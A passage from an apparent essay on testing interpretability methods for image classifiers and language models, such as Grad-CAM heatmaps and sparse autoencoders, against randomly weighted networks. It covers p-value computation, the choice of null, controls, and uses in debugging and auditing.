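Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had another language model describe each feature and then scored how well the descriptions predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix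 it in Post"*, cite both this result and Adebayo and colleagues' saliency-map findings. They treat distinguishing three kinds of structure as an open problem: structure that comes from the input data, structure that reflects the model's processing, and structure that exists mainly in the researchers' minds.

The replies in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, mostly blame the scoring method for the result. Many features of a random network respond to a single word or word fragment, and "active on this word" is an easy description to get right. One reply quotes an earlier test by the AI company Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights, in which researchers could make little sense of the features that responded to more than one word.

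Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this explanation. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the random ones. So the features of trained and random networks can look alike on one statistic and different on another, and a heatmap test needs a statistic that fits the claim being tested.

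### From a heatmap to a p-value

For heatmaps, the test could go like this:

1. State the claim, for example that Grad-CAM puts more of its map on the dog than it would if the network had learned nothing.
2. Choose a statistic, such as the share of the map's total that falls inside the dog's outline, averaged over 200 photographs.
3. Compute it for the trained network and for R random networks, with R fixed in advance.
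4. Report p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high)/(R + 1).

Suppose the dogs fill 30% of the average photograph and the trained network scores 0.52. The 99 random networks average 0.36, and only one of them scores higher than the trained network, at 0.55. Then p = (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02.

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network. If its weights were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first or second 2% of the time. This reasoning works for any R, but a small R limits how low p can go. The lowest possible p is 0.05 with 19 random networks and 0.01 with 99. Cao and Wu used three random draws in their localisation experiments, so p could not have been lower than 0.25 even if the trained network had outperformed all three.

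Even with fully random comparison networks, up to one untrained network in 20 would still pass at a threshold of 0.05, so Méloux and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that no dead salmon can remain. Even more would pass if researchers kept adding random networks until p dropped below the threshold.

Testing many photographs separately would repeat the salmon mistake. In 20 separate tests of an untrained network, one on average could give a p-value of 0.05 or below by chance. Averaging the statistic over all the photographs avoids this by giving a single test. Someone who needs a result for each of the 20 photographs can divide the threshold by 20, but reaching the new threshold of 0.0025 takes at least 399 random networks.

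The test also needs a rule for scoring blank maps, which Grad-CAM often produces for an untrained network. The share of a blank map that falls on the dog is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Counting it as zero would lower the untrained network's scores and make the test too easy to pass. It seems fairer to treat a blank map as a uniform one, which would score 0.30 here.

A low p doesn't mean a large difference. For example, SCDA maps from different untrained networks should be nearly alike, so their scores would be close together. A trained network could then beat all 99 untrained networks by one percentage point and get p = 0.01. The trained network's score and the spread of the untrained networks' scores therefore belong in the report next to p.

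### When a perfect map fails

The share of the map that falls on the dog measures whether the map finds the dog, but the network may not have used the dog. For attribution methods, Méloux and colleagues suggest using the correlation between the map's scores and the actual effects of interventions instead. For a heatmap, an occlusion test could measure those effects.

This statistic is closer to what most users want to know, but a perfect method can fail the test. In the linear model f(x) = w·x, setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by exactly wᵢxᵢ, which is the pixel's score in gradient times input. The correlation is 1 for the trained model and for every random one, so p = (1 + R)/(R + 1) = 1. The method fails because it explains the random models correctly too. Heap and colleagues allow for the same possibility with autoencoders, which might be faithfully describing the simple computation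 that a random network performs.

One way around this is to measure the intervention effects only in the trained network and correlate every map with them. A method passes if the trained network's own map predicts these effects better than the maps of random networks do. In the linear model, gradient times input would pass easily, because a map made with unrelated weights has the wrong sign at about half of the pixels.

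### Which weights to randomise

Replacing all the weights with new random ones removes everything the network learned but keeps the architecture, the images and the heatmap method, so it is the natural way to test whether training affects the map at all. But trained weights also differ from new random ones in simple statistics such as their mean and variance, and these differences can affect the result. Heap and colleagues found that random networks whose weights matched the trained ones in mean and variance gave results closer to the trained network's than the model's actual initial weights did.

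Shuffling the trained weights within each layer goes further, since it keeps each layer's weight values and changes only their arrangement. For example, if most of a layer's weights are negative, most of its ReLUs will probably stay off after the shuffle. A trained network that beats its shuffled copies does so because of how its weights are arranged.

Randomising only the readout keeps the trained filters but replaces the learned link between filters and classes with a random one. If the trained network beats this null, its map depends on what it learned about the class, not only on which parts of a photograph activate its filters. The table continues the invented example, in which the trained network scores 0.52.

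| What is random (invented numbers) | Average random score | Random networks at 0.52 or above | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, drawn afresh | 0.36 | 1 of 99 | 0.02 |
| All weights, shuffled within each layer | 0.38 | 3 of 99 | 0.04 |
| Readout only | 0.47 | 24 of 99 | 0.25 |

Given these results, the map depends on the learned filters, but there is no good evidence that the "dog" weights in the readout improve it. The filters might respond strongly to any animal. SCDA could never pass the readout test because it doesn't use the readout. All 99 networks would tie with the trained one, and p would be 1.

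The choice of null can reverse the result, so the claim should state which null was used. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how language models explain their own answers, faced this problem with directions in a model's activations. It compared each fitted direction with random directions of the same general kind and with directions fitted to shuffled labels. Only the shuffled-label comparison, which was stricter, distinguished real effects from artefacts of the fitting. For heatmaps, the closest equivalent is Adebayo and colleagues' random-label test, but it requires a full training run for each comparison network, while generating random weights takes almost no compute.

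Another control keeps the trained network and randomises the method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values and applied it to a trained language model. Its features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. A heatmap that ignores the network, such as the output of an edge detector or a fixed blob in the centre, can also serve as a control. If the blob put 0.55 of its total on the dogs in the invented example, the trained network's map would have passed the main test but located the dogs less well than a heatmap made without any network.

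### What a pass supports

A pass is evidence that the map depends on what the network learned, at least in the respect the statistic measures. It does not show that the map identifies the features the network used. Grad-CAM on the VGG16 with the blocked readout could well pass, even though part of its map covers an area the network can't use.

A deeper difficulty is that an explanation can predict the output perfectly and still omit a unit that matters. In a toy system from Méloux and colleagues, two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. An explanation that mentions only A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one that mentions only B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because they are equally simple. Switching on each unit separately by hand, with the input off, shows that both matter, because the output comes on each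 time.

Comparison with a random network can show that an explanation would not have appeared without training. It can't settle this question, because both of these explanations describe something real in the system.

### Finding the object

If a heatmap only has to put a box around the object, its value depends on how often the box is right on photographs with known boxes, and on whether a simpler method does as well. It doesn't matter whether training shaped the heatmap, so an untrained network that finds the bird is a useful tool. Comparing the trained network with a random one shows only whether training was worthwhile for this purpose. For SCDA with a ResNet-50, training made little difference, so a centred box of well-chosen size is the more important comparison.

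### Debugging a model

Suppose an engineer suspects that a classifier recognises horses by a watermark, and the heatmap is bright there. An untrained network's Grad-CAM map also tends to highlight features like white lettering on a dark corner, so the engineer should compare the share of the trained network's map that falls on the watermark with the share in untrained networks. If the trained network's share is larger, the suspicion is worth pursuing.

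The next step is to change the photographs, and the toy system shows why the choice of change matters. If either a horse or a watermark is enough for the network to answer "horse", erasing the watermark from horse photographs won't change the answer, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the network ignores the watermark. Pasting the watermark onto photographs without horses would show that the network uses it. Biderman and colleagues ask more generally that an interpretation predict when a model will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour.

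A map that fails the test can still be useful. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their framework because it is meant to generate hypotheses. An engineer who notices the watermark because of a poor heatmap still has something to check.

### Auditing a decision

A heatmap has to meet a higher standard in an audit, because an audit concerns a single decision, such as a network's decision to flag one patient's scan. A p-value averaged over 200 other images doesn't show whether the map for that scan would pass the test. An auditor can run the test on the scan alone, but a pass would show only that training affected the map. Another network trained on the same data might flag the same scan and produce a clearly different map, as Woerl and colleagues' golf ball example suggests.

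The people being audited may also have an interest in what the map shows. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Dombrowski and others, who altered images so that the heatmaps changed while the predictions stayed the same. Comparing a map with those from random networks does not protect against this, because random networks would be unlikely to reproduce a map tuned to the trained network. The doctored map should therefore pass easily.

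A patient who asks whether the network would have decided differently without a certain shadow on the scan is asking a causal question. Sarpong and Commey point out that gradient-based maps measure association, and that they become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that are even more rarely true. They see confusing association with causation as a major source of misreadings where the stakes are high. The direct way to answer the patient is to edit the shadow out of the scan and run the network again. Because the network might react to the editing itself, the auditor should also make edits of the same size elsewhere in the scan and check that they don't change the decision.
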